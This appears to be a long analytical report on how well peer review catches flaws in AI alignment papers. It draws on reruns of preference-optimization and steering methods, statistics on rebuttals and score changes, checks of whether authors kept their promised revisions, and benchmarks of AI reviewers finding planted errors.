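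*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection of pairs with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The comparison covered several judges and four models with up to seven billion parameters. Active selection had no consistent advantage, although each training cycle took about 20 times as long. But it protected one weak model, Gemma-2B, from collapse. In harmlessness training with one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's scores on tests of general ability by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection didn't lower them. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 because some runs failed badly and others didn't.

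Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of newer models, whose answers are already informative enough that random pairs work well. Active selection may have helped the models of 2024, and Oh and colleagues tested only one form of it, so their result doesn't mean that ICML's reviewers overlooked a flaw.

In the experiment, some models trained with a small, weak judge won over 90% of comparisons with their starting point according to that judge, but their scores on general tests dropped by more than ten points. A paper that reported only the win rate would have presented these damaged models as a success.

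A paper can also include a baseline but tune it poorly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which NeurIPS published in 2023, trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers have since proposed many variants, including two accepted in 2024, SimPO at NeurIPS and KTO at ICML. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared SimPO and KTO with DPO and their own variant, RPO-bwd. They tuned each method and used the same starting models and preference data for all of them. A large reward model provided the ground truth for both labelling the data and testing the results, so they could measure how well each method optimized its intended target.

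| Method | Wins against the starting model, 8 billion parameters | The same, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RPO-bwd | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |

SimPO came out slightly ahead of DPO on the smaller model and slightly behind on the larger one. Sun and colleagues conclude that DPO, SimPO and RPO-bwd perform similarly when well tuned. KTO did worse, but a test with paired data doesn't measure its ability to learn from single answers labelled good or bad.

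*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO and SimPO on another model, with a similar result. SimPO averaged 62.4 over eleven benchmarks and DPO 63.4. But DPO led by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers, while SimPO led by 1.6 on a programming test. Reporting only one of these benchmarks could therefore have made either method look better.

If the papers introducing the variants used poorly tuned baselines, the variants' advantage would fade once someone else tuned both methods, as it did here. These comparisons can't prove that the baselines were weak, because the models and data differed. Reviewers could hardly have spotted a poorly tuned baseline from a results table.

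Sun and colleagues also found that scores on MT-Bench, a popular test of aligned models, fluctuated so much during training that they showed hardly any trend, even though the true judge's scores rose clearly in the same runs. Small MT-Bench differences in published papers may therefore be noise.

Another of their results limits what a paper can claim for online training. The online version of RPO-bwd won 85.7% of comparisons on the larger model when it had access to the true judge. It won 52.9%, barely better than no training, when it instead used a reward model that learned the judge's preferences from the preference data. When the true judges are people, developers usually have only a learned reward model.

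### Steering models by prompt or by feature

Sometimes the obvious baseline is to ask the model for what one wants, as in the invented sycophancy paper. This baseline has been a problem for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features seem to correspond to a concept, such as baseball, and researchers can strengthen one to steer what the model writes.

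*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ways to make a model include a given concept in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four locations across two models. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

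Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. They did worse than even a simple technique that takes the difference between the model's average activity on texts with and without the concept and adds it to the model's activity as it writes.

Some of that gap may have come from how Wu and colleagues ran the autoencoders. They relied on existing descriptions, written by language models, of what each feature represents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. With these changes, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as fine-tuning with small adapters, but still worse than prompting.

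Jørgensen and Hansen filtered for features that strongly affect the output, then kept only the 50 best matches for each set of posts. Their result shows how well a good feature can work, not how easily someone could find one for an arbitrary concept. They also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. This objection matters if the aim is to understand the model's internals. But someone who only wants to control the output can use prompting, so a paper that recommends steering for this purpose should include prompting as a baseline.

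AxBench is only partly evidence about peer review, because Anthropic published the best-known demonstration of steering with these features on its own website in 2024, without conference review. ICML did accept AxBench itself in 2025, so reviewers approved a critical comparison that may not have tested the criticized method at its best.

### Familiarity with the test

These reruns reveal little about train-test overlap. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a subtler problem. A fine-tuned model may beat its base model because it has practised the type of question and the expected answer format, even if it has never seen the test questions. To separate practice from ability, they gave every model some practice before testing it:

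1. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which taught it the format.
2. They let the model answer the benchmark's questions many times without showing it the correct answers.
3. They treated its most common answer to each question as correct and rewarded the model for agreeing with it.
4. They then measured accuracy in the usual way.

Before this treatment, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. Models trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, so the treatment does not erase all differences.

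Letting models practise on the test questions seems unfair because they could memorize the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split a benchmark in half, let models practise on one half and tested them on both. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, which suggests that the models had not just memorized answers.

The 27-point figure can't be assumed to hold for alignment methods, but the same mechanism could operate there. If researchers train a model on thousands of prompts that resemble a sycophancy test, the model may learn what that test rewards. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't reveal this. A reviewer could ask for a test in a different style and for a baseline with some exposure to the test format, such as the model before this training with a few example answers in its prompt.

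### Tracing the flaws back to the reviews

A failed rerun shows that a flaw remained after review, but not that every reviewer missed it, because one of them may have raised it without effect. None of these reruns included a check of the original reviews, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch flaws.

Such a check is possible for some papers. The NeurIPS page for Lin and colleagues' FLAME paper links to OpenReview, where the conference publishes reviews of accepted papers. A reader could look there for any doubts about the paper's helpfulness claim, read the authors' reply, and compare the submission with the final version.

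The reruns do show what it took to find each problem, and therefore what reviewers could reasonably have noticed.

| Problem | What it took to find it |
|---|---|
| KnowRL's accuracy can rise while correct answers fall | The definition of accuracy and a count of refusals |
| KnowRL's points favor declining unless the model is fairly sure | The list of points and one line of algebra |
| FactGRPO's reward counts irrelevant claims | The formula |
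| FAITH gives three-word biographies | Trying the trained model on prompts that call for long answers |
| SimPO has no consistent advantage over DPO | Training both methods with several settings |
| FLAME makes the model less helpful | Rebuilding the method and retraining a large model |

A careful reader could have found the problems with KnowRL's points and FactGRPO's formula from the papers alone, but not FLAME's loss of helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues spent 547 GPU-hours on FLAME, or more than 11 days with the two processors they used. A reviewer with five other papers and four weeks can't do that, and could at most have asked for a second judge or a repeated training run.

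Studies that trace flaws back to reviews also have to guard against hindsight. Reviewers ask for more baselines on almost every paper, so a routine request can look like a correct warning if the method later loses to a simple baseline. A fair study would include papers whose results held up, and the people reading the reviews wouldn't know which papers those were. It would count a flaw as detected only if a reviewer had named the comparison or claim that later failed.

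### Which papers get rerun

Researchers don't choose papers to rerun at random. They are more likely to pick a result that looks too good, or one that they failed to build on. Suppose that a share *f* of published alignment papers have a serious flaw, and that flawed papers are *k* times as likely as sound ones to be rerun. The share of flawed papers among the reruns is then

*kf*/(*kf* + 1 − *f*).

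If 20% of papers are seriously flawed and suspicion makes them five times as likely to be rerun (both figures are invented), 56% of reruns would find a serious flaw. A reader who took the reruns as typical would overestimate the share of flawed papers almost threefold. Defences against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model misbehave, are rerun especially often because other researchers compete to break them. These reruns often show that the defence is weaker than reported.

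Publication adds to the bias because a failed reproduction makes a more interesting paper than a successful one. Researchers who propose a new method also have a reason to show that older ones perform poorly. Wu and colleagues introduced their own steering method along with AxBench, and Sun and colleagues recommend RPO-bwd.

Flaws are more likely to stay hidden in papers that are harder to rerun because they lack code or data or required enormous computing power. Someone with a small budget who fails to reproduce a result may also assume the mistake was their own and publish nothing.

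Amatya and colleagues chose the five factuality methods to cover different kinds of training, and nothing suggests that they picked them because the results looked doubtful. But even if the five had been a random sample, five failures out of five would only imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 48% of such papers don't reproduce in full. Reproducing in full is also a strict standard. If a paper makes four separate claims and each has a 90% chance of reproducing, all four will reproduce only 66% of the time.

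A random sample of accepted alignment papers would give a much better estimate. The five-method study took at least 837 GPU-hours, or about 170 per method. At that rate, 50 papers would take around 8,400 GPU-hours. But several of the five methods received far less training than in the original experiments, so running every method in the sample with its full training budget would take much longer.

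## Whether rebuttals and conditional acceptance get flaws fixed

Reruns find flaws after publication, when other researchers may already be using the method. Authors can fix flaws earlier, because conferences send them the reviews before making a decision and let them respond in a rebuttal. A rebuttal can improve the paper or only raise its score. Most studies measure scores, because few conferences compare the final paper with what its authors promised. The studies cover machine learning and language processing papers in general and don't report results for alignment papers separately.

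### How often scores change

Reviewers seldom changed their scores in the older records that Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) collected in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*. At NeurIPS in 2016, scores changed in 9.8% of 12,154 reviews after the rebuttal, and about two thirds of reviewers took no part in the discussion. At ACL in 2018, 13% of scores changed, which probably affected the decision on 6.6% of papers. A program chair of a 2013 language processing conference called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors".

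Score changes have since become more common. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared ICLR's initial scores with the final ones. Reviewers raised 17% of scores in 2024 and 23% in 2025, and lowered about 1% each year. At EMNLP 2025, 29.7% of scores changed, according to *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026). Most of those changes were only half a point, but two thirds of the half-point changes fell at boundaries where they could alter the recommendation.

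At ICLR 2025, about half of the papers ended with a higher average score than they started with. The conference accepted 56% of these and 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same, which implies that 88% of accepted papers had gained in score. But Arbuzov and colleagues found that three quarters of the accepted papers would have been the same if ICLR had accepted the same number by their initial scores. They also point out that the records don't show whether a higher score led to an acceptance or came after the area chair had already decided.

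Some changes are unrelated to the authors' reply. Kargaran and colleagues found that many reviewers changed their scores, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors had replied. An earlier study, *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023), found that 2.82% of reviews changed even when authors sent no rebuttal.

### Which replies go with higher scores

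To find out which replies persuade reviewers, Kargaran and colleagues had a language model classify the rebuttals for a sample of 4,000 ICLR papers. They then fitted a regression to predict whether a reviewer raised, lowered or kept the score. A positive coefficient in the table means the feature is associated with raised scores.

| Feature | Coefficient for a raised score |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's own first score | −1.01 |
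| The other reviewers' average first score | +0.55 |
| Vague or generic defence | −0.29 |
| Clarification backed by evidence | +0.23 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 |
| Promise of future changes | +0.09 |

The two strongest features here are scores that reviewers gave before the authors responded. A reviewer whose initial score is low when the others' are high is the most likely to raise it. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, had found the same pattern at ACL 2018, where the authors' response had only a marginal effect.

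Giving evidence in a reply seems to help, but a bare statement of agreement or disagreement has almost as large a coefficient. The coefficients for types of reply are imprecise. The one for promises varied by about 0.08 between runs of the analysis, so it may well be zero. New experiments and added baselines are not among the strongest features that Kargaran and colleagues list, although the model may have classified some of them as evidence. The study therefore doesn't show whether adding the baseline that a reviewer asked for will raise the score.

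It also doesn't show that evidence causes the higher scores. Authors can easily produce evidence when a reviewer has misread a table, but may have to be vague when the criticism is right and they can't fix the problem. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) identifies this confounding as the main difficulty in measuring the effect of rebuttals.

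A reviewer who thought the authors had fixed a flawed evaluation would have reason to change the paper's soundness rating. But of the 10,728 reviews at ICLR 2025 with a raised overall score, only 1,325 (12%) also had a changed soundness rating. *Paper Copilot* (2025), which analysed the same conference, also concludes that rebuttals mainly affected the overall score. Some reviewers may have been convinced about soundness without updating that rating. Even so, these figures are weak evidence that thousands of evaluations were fixed.

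### Two trials of how reviewers change their minds

One explanation for unchanged scores is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate after learning something new. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this with 108 computer science researchers, who each reviewed the same fake paper in a mock conference. The paper showed its main result in an animated graph. The control group saw the working animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame, in which the rating rose only to 2.23. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

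If reviewers anchor, the revised scores should remain below those of the control group. The team compared the groups using the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, counting ties as half. A value of 0.50 means no difference.

| | Rating of the paper's evaluation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.64 | 0.59 |
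| After the correction | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The correction closed the gap completely, so the trial gives no good evidence of anchoring, but it can't rule out a moderate amount. With two groups of 54, the margin of error is about 0.11, and the value would have been 0.57 if half of the original gap in the evaluation rating had persisted.

The trial suggests that reviewers will accept a clear correction that plainly improves the paper. Few rebuttals offer one. The experimenters also deliberately blamed a technical fault, so that reviewers would have no reason to mark the authors down for a mistake. In a real review, marking them down can be reasonable, because authors who overlooked 300 duplicated prompts may have overlooked other things.

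The second trial, at ICML 2020, tested whether reviewers tend to follow whoever speaks first in their discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, in *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, randomly divided 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed into two groups. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers and the most negative reviewer to open it for the other 789. If reviewers followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted more papers from the first group. The request did change who spoke first, but the acceptance rates did not differ.

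Speaking first therefore gives a reviewer who has found a flaw no advantage over speaking later. But the reviewers had already written their reviews when the discussion began, so the trial did not test whether reviewers follow each other's scores. In another experiment, which Liu, Jecmen and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers.

### What happens to a lone objection

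Most issues in the NeurIPS 2021 reviews came from only one of a paper's reviewers. If that reviewer has found a serious flaw and gives a low score, the others should ideally check the claim and lower theirs. At ICLR, scores mostly went up instead. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewers in 2025 raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above.

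About three in ten papers that authors did not withdraw had one review that scored at least two points below each of the others. The critical reviewer raised the score in half of these cases, and ICLR accepted 53% of those papers. It accepted 19% when the reviewer did not raise the score. So a lone critic has considerable influence, but only if they don't move their score towards the others.

Many of these critics were probably wrong and had good reason to change their scores. A rebuttal can easily correct a reviewer who overlooked a baseline in the appendix. But if reviewers also convinced each other of correct objections during discussion, they should lower high scores fairly often, but they lowered only 1.5% of scores on papers that reached a decision. Some reviewers may have accepted a colleague's objection and told the area chair without changing their own score.

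The 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees also tests whether rebuttals and discussion bring out facts about a paper. If they do, the committees' opinions of it should become more alike. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 when authors received the reviews to 0.586 at the end.

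Agreement within a committee grows much more. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. These values are lower than those from NeurIPS partly because they compare single reviews, which vary more than averages. The most likely explanation is that reviewers mostly converge on a view particular to their committee. But part of the difference could have a more favorable explanation. Each NeurIPS committee received its own rebuttal, so a flaw raised in one discussion might never have reached the other. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation without new information, the ICLR correlation rose only to 0.26, so real discussions may have added information.

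ICLR 2026 had to decide which papers to accept without revised scores. During the discussion, someone released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. The relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. This suggests that area chairs can weigh a rebuttal without relying on reviewers to update their scores, though it does not establish that revised scores would have led to the same papers being accepted.

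### Whether promised changes reach the final paper

Liu, Guo and colleagues note that authors couldn't revise the PDF during review at NeurIPS 2021. Under such a rule, authors can only promise repairs before the committee decides. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) examined whether authors keep such promises. They used language models to extract each commitment from the rebuttals and look for it in the final paper.

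| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Commitments per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Commitments not found in the final paper | 24% | 27% |
| Share of these that concerned experiments or comparisons | 28% | 32% |

In one example, authors wrote that they would evaluate their method on the MovieCoref dataset, but the final paper had results only for other datasets. Experiments and comparisons were the largest category of missing commitments at both conferences. They were also the most common kind of commitment, so the last row doesn't show that authors break them more often than other kinds.

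The overall rates are less certain than they look, because the checking was unreliable. When Chen and Gurevych tested three language models against human annotations, the models were right in 74% to 78% of cases, and people did no better. Suppose that a checker is right with probability *a*, whether or not the authors kept the promise, and that they broke a share *u* of their promises. The checker then reports as broken a share of

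*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

A checker with *a* = 0.75 would report 25% of promises as broken even if authors had kept every one, so the true share of broken promises could be close to zero. It could also be well above 24% if the models mostly erred by counting passing mentions as kept promises.

The result is harder still to interpret because two features of the data shift the measured failure rate in opposite directions. The models counted statements such as "we have added" as commitments, and authors are unlikely to remove a change they have already made. This lowers the measured rate, especially at ICLR, where authors can upload revisions during the discussion. On the other hand, ICLR accepted only about 3,700 papers in 2025, so the 7,192 papers must include many that it did not accept. Their authors had no final version to prepare and less reason to finish the work.

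Chen and Gurevych warn against assuming bad faith when a promised experiment is missing, since authors may have run it and got an inconclusive result, or run out of time. But a missing baseline can look innocent and still mislead readers. If the promised baseline beats the new method, the authors have a strong reason to leave it out, and readers of the final paper won't learn that anyone ran it. Chen and Gurevych propose giving authors an automatically generated list of their commitments and requiring them to point to each change or explain its absence. They estimate that the automatic check costs about three cents per paper.

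Lu's comparison of first drafts and final versions at EMNLP 2025 shows that authors revise the parts that matter most, the methods and results. It measures revision as the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace, relative to the length of the text. The median was 0.31 for those sections and 0.13 for introductions and conclusions. Papers with middling to low scores changed the most in length.

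Such figures don't show whether authors repaired an experiment or only described the old one at greater length. They do suggest that authors add evidence more readily than they withdraw claims. In the invented sycophancy paper, the authors could add a row to the results table for the one-line instruction but leave "makes models honest" in the abstract, so people who read only the abstract would be no better informed.

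A more direct study would check whether flaws that reviewers correctly identified remain in the final papers. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for language processing conferences, would make this possible because it keeps every version of a paper and its scores. ICLR's archive might also work, although Lu disagrees with Kargaran and colleagues about whether its first drafts are still available.

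### Acceptance with conditions

Under conditional acceptance, authors must make the changes the committee names, not just promise them, and someone checks the changes before the acceptance takes effect. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two papers each had two committees that disagreed about a fatal flaw. The committees set the conditions together, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not describe the flaws or the conditions, so readers cannot judge from their account how much the papers improved. With a single committee, each paper would presumably have been accepted without conditions or rejected, depending on which committee it got.

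Other venues build revision into the review process. At the journal TMLR, reviewers list the changes they want and mark which are critical to their recommendation. An action editor, whose role resembles an area chair's, can accept a paper subject to minor revisions and then checks the new version. TMLR's main criterion is whether the evidence supports the claims, so authors can answer an objection either by adding evidence or by claiming less. Claiming less takes almost no work and directly fixes an unsupported claim.

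Bianchi and colleagues found slightly more objective mistakes per paper in TMLR than at ICLR or NeurIPS, so an editor's check does not guarantee a paper without errors. But the editor checks only the changes named as conditions of acceptance, and the audit did not cover missing baselines, so it provides no evidence on whether conditional acceptance gets missing baselines added.

ACL Rolling Review reviews papers in cycles and does not commit to accepting them. Authors can revise a paper, explain their changes in a letter and submit it to a later cycle, where they can ask for the same reviewers. A reviewer who complained about a missing comparison can then check whether it was added. If the original reviewers are unavailable, new ones may raise different objections, and the authors have to start again.

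In 2019 and 2020, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 committee members from leading computer security conferences for *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*. These conferences could accept a paper, reject it or ask for revisions. They had moved from one deadline a year to between two and four, which gave authors time for major revisions. For smaller changes, some conferences appoint a "shepherd", a committee member who works with the authors until the paper meets the conditions. Shepherding is separate from the badges that security conferences award for working artifacts.

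In the interviews, committee members also complained that some authors resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, almost unchanged, until they get lucky. Authors who dislike a condition of acceptance can do the same, so demanding conditions work best when acceptance is valuable and the alternative venues are no more lenient.

Someone other than a reviewer can check whether a flaw was fixed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents and people checked again after authors had responded to reports of problems with their code and data.

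### Time, cost and rushed experiments

Checking whether accepted papers met their conditions would add little to the work of reviewing. ICLR 2026 collected 76,139 reviews and accepted 5,355 papers. If someone had spent as long checking each accepted paper as a reviewer spends on a review, the workload would have grown by 7%. Most papers would need a much shorter check or none.

The bigger problem is the time authors need. NeurIPS gave them one week for their first response in 2021, and ICLR gave them two weeks for revisions in its 2025 cycle. How much they can do in that time depends on the flaw, as the sycophancy paper shows.

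| Flaw | Possible condition | Work for the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 test prompts were in the training data | Report results on the other 700 | Recalculate the scores |
| No prompting baseline | Test several versions of the one-line instruction | Generate and score new answers, without training |
| "Makes models honest" | Claim only less sycophancy on this test | Rewrite a few sentences |
| No comparison with another training method | Train the same model with both methods, several times | Possibly weeks of computing |

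The first three conditions fit easily into two weeks. The last may not, given how long Amatya and colleagues needed to rerun FLAME.

Critics worry that short deadlines produce rushed experiments, and for baselines this is a serious objection. If a reviewer asks for the one-line instruction baseline, authors in a hurry may test a single clumsy wording, and the reviewer may raise the score for a comparison that is still unfair. The flaw is then harder to notice than a missing baseline, because a reader would have to rerun the baseline to discover that it was done badly.

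If conditional acceptance requires a new method to beat a baseline instruction, authors have even less incentive to word that instruction well. A committee can avoid this by requiring only that they run the experiment and report it honestly, but it would then have to accept the paper even if the method loses to the baseline.

Reviewers sometimes make the time pressure worse. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) describes a case in which two critical reviewers only acknowledged the authors' rebuttal. When a colleague asked them to explain their remaining concerns, they named missing experiments, including a combination of two existing methods, but by then the authors could no longer reply. The request may have had merit, but the only ways left to act on it were to reject the paper or accept it with a condition.

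Rushed replies also seem to do less well. At ICLR 2025, scores rose in nearly a third of cases when authors first replied between about five and eleven days after the reviews came out, and less often when they replied very early or near the deadline. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that early replies may have been rushed, but that they may also have come from authors with very low scores, who had little chance anyway.

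A later deadline, as at the security conferences, gives authors months instead of days to revise. The delay matters little to readers, because authors can usually post a preprint in the meantime, although that preprint may still contain the flaw. The delay is harder on authors, particularly students who need an accepted paper to graduate or find a job. Because a base model can be out of date within a year, authors may also finish the revised experiment after people have lost interest in the question.

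## Trials and tests of AI reviewers

Several conferences have tried AI reviewers, which are language models or systems built on them that write reviews or search papers for errors. An AI reviewer's detection rate is much easier to measure than a person's, because experimenters can give it hundreds of papers with planted errors without taking up anyone's reviewing time. The tests cover machine learning papers in general, or other fields, and none gives separate results for alignment papers.

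### From short made-up papers to real ones

For an early test in *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. They asked GPT-4 in three ways whether the claims were correct, collected three answers each time, and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers identified it. GPT-4 found seven of the 13 errors and raised false alarms about two of the papers. Eight other models found none. None of the six papers whose errors GPT-4 missed included a complete proof, so it could not find a faulty step and would have needed outside knowledge. Liu and Shah also noticed that asking about errors worked better than asking for a review.

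In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues used full papers that ICML had accepted in 2025. A language model listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model then searched for the error, and the researchers discarded any error it found. Only 5% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, passed all the filters. The final test has 713 papers with one error each.

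Five models then read the papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, ranking a passage with the planted error first in 9% of papers, in the top three in 19%, and in the top ten in 39%. These rates are low partly because the filters had removed the easy errors.

The ranking matters because someone has to check the passages the reviewer lists. GPT-5 named about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person who checked all of them would read about 22 for every planted error found. Checking only the first passage in each paper's list would lower that to 11 but miss 91% of the errors. Some passages without a planted error may contain genuine mistakes, so reading them isn't necessarily wasted effort.

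### Results by error type and severity

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of errors. The benchmark used 15 machine learning preprints that appeared on a single day in July, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models. The researchers made three copies of each paper and planted four errors in each copy, for a total of 180. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or "general issues", a mixed category that runs from typos to abstracts that contradict the rest of the paper.

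Some models received a one-sentence request to write a referee report, and others 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The benchmark also included Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that can run programs, and Skepthical, the team's system, which combines several models with software for checking equations and calculations.

| Reviewer | General | Mathematics | Numbers | Citations | All errors |
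|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 84% | 91% | 91% | 58% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 84% | 78% | 91% | 53% | 77% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 76% | 71% | 87% | 60% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 69% | 78% | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 69% | 78% | 80% | 29% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 67% | 40% | 56% | 13% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 29% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 11% |

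The gap between the top two systems could be due to chance, but the instructions made a much bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.7 found 44% of the errors with a one-sentence prompt and 72% with the long instructions, so a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot and just asks for a review gets a much weaker check than the model can provide.

Each type of error came in three degrees of severity. A subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one gave an equation impossible units. The reviewers generally caught errors more often the more severe they were, but GPT-5.5 with long instructions, Claude Code and Skepthical found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors in the machine learning papers and in a second set of papers from astrophysics.

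These rates are far above the 1 in 79 from Shah's experiment with human reviewers and the 29% from the BMJ trial, but the errors differed too much for a direct comparison. Nearly all the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted conflict with something checkable, such as another sentence, a calculation or a cited paper. They excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because people often disagree about what is adequate, so the 81% result is little evidence of how well AI reviewers catch missing baselines.

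### Overstated claims and flawed experiments

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for the flaws that matter most in alignment papers. It used 220 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had chosen for talks in 2025. Language models planted eight types of error in these papers, with an average of more than ten usable errors per paper. The types include overstated or unsupported claims and flaws in the experimental protocol, such as invalid baselines and inconsistent evaluation settings.

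The table shows the share of errors found in the ICML papers under the most thorough of three set-ups, in which several specialised agents searched each paper.

| Model that searched | Model that planted the errors | All errors | Overstated claims | Protocol flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 81% | 62% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | 70% | 62% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini | 57% | 45% | 47% |

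The first row may overstate GPT-5's ability, because a model can be unusually good at recognizing the kind of error it writes itself. In all three rows, overstated claims were harder to find than the average error. Unlike a wrong number, which contradicts another number, an overstated claim may contradict nothing, so the reader has to judge how much the evidence supports. Errors in the abstract were the hardest to find, and the invented sycophancy paper's claim that the method "makes models honest" is in its abstract.

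Like human reviewers, AI reviewers must weigh the flaws they notice. Tu and colleagues compared GPT-5's reviews of real ICLR 2026 submissions before and after a separate search for errors. The score fell in 11 of the 36 cases where the search led to new or stronger criticism of a paper's logic, but in only 2 of the 14 where it led to new or stronger criticism of the experimental protocol. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an AI reviewer can report a bad baseline without lowering the paper's score.

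### Errors of omission

The psychology test by Litvak shows most clearly what AI reviewers miss. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors, the most of any system, and the weakest, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, no system pointed out that one paper lacked a statement, which Litvak had removed, that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the best.

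Litvak first planted simpler errors, but the models found nearly all of them, and the test became difficult only once it included deletions. Litvak also cites an earlier benchmark in which models did badly at identifying what someone had removed from a document, even when given both versions, while a reviewer sees only one.

A missing baseline is also an omission, so an AI reviewer could check every statement in the sycophancy paper without noticing it. Missing baselines may still be easier to find than Litvak's seven deletions, because models have probably read thousands of requests for more baselines. A missing statement about unreported measures stands out less, since many sound papers don't include one. But an AI reviewer might learn to ask for more baselines every time, and it would then get credit for finding the missing baseline in a flawed paper even though it would ask the same of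 a sound one.

A direct test of whether an AI reviewer notices a missing baseline would take papers with a decisive baseline, delete it and every reference to it, and count how often the reviewer asks for that comparison. It would also count the other comparisons the reviewer requests, because a reviewer that habitually asks for many could name the missing one by chance. None of the studies described here reports such a result. *PaperAudit-Bench*, by Tu and colleagues, includes invalid baselines among its protocol flaws but doesn't separate them from the others. The closest alternative is a test of the system that reviewed papers for a large AI conference in 2025.

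### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating the computing credits. As Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe, the system worked in several stages:

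1. It converted the PDF to text and kept both versions.
2. It examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance one after another. It could run code to check the evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance.
3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
4. It criticized its own draft, looking for unsupported statements and conflicts with the paper, and then revised it.

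The AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score, and did not replace any human reviewer. Papers had at least two human reviews in the first phase. Those that advanced received more, and their authors could respond to the AI review in their rebuttal.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. A second model judged whether the review explicitly identified each error. The researchers compared the full system with a single prompt.

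| Where the error was | Number of errors | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
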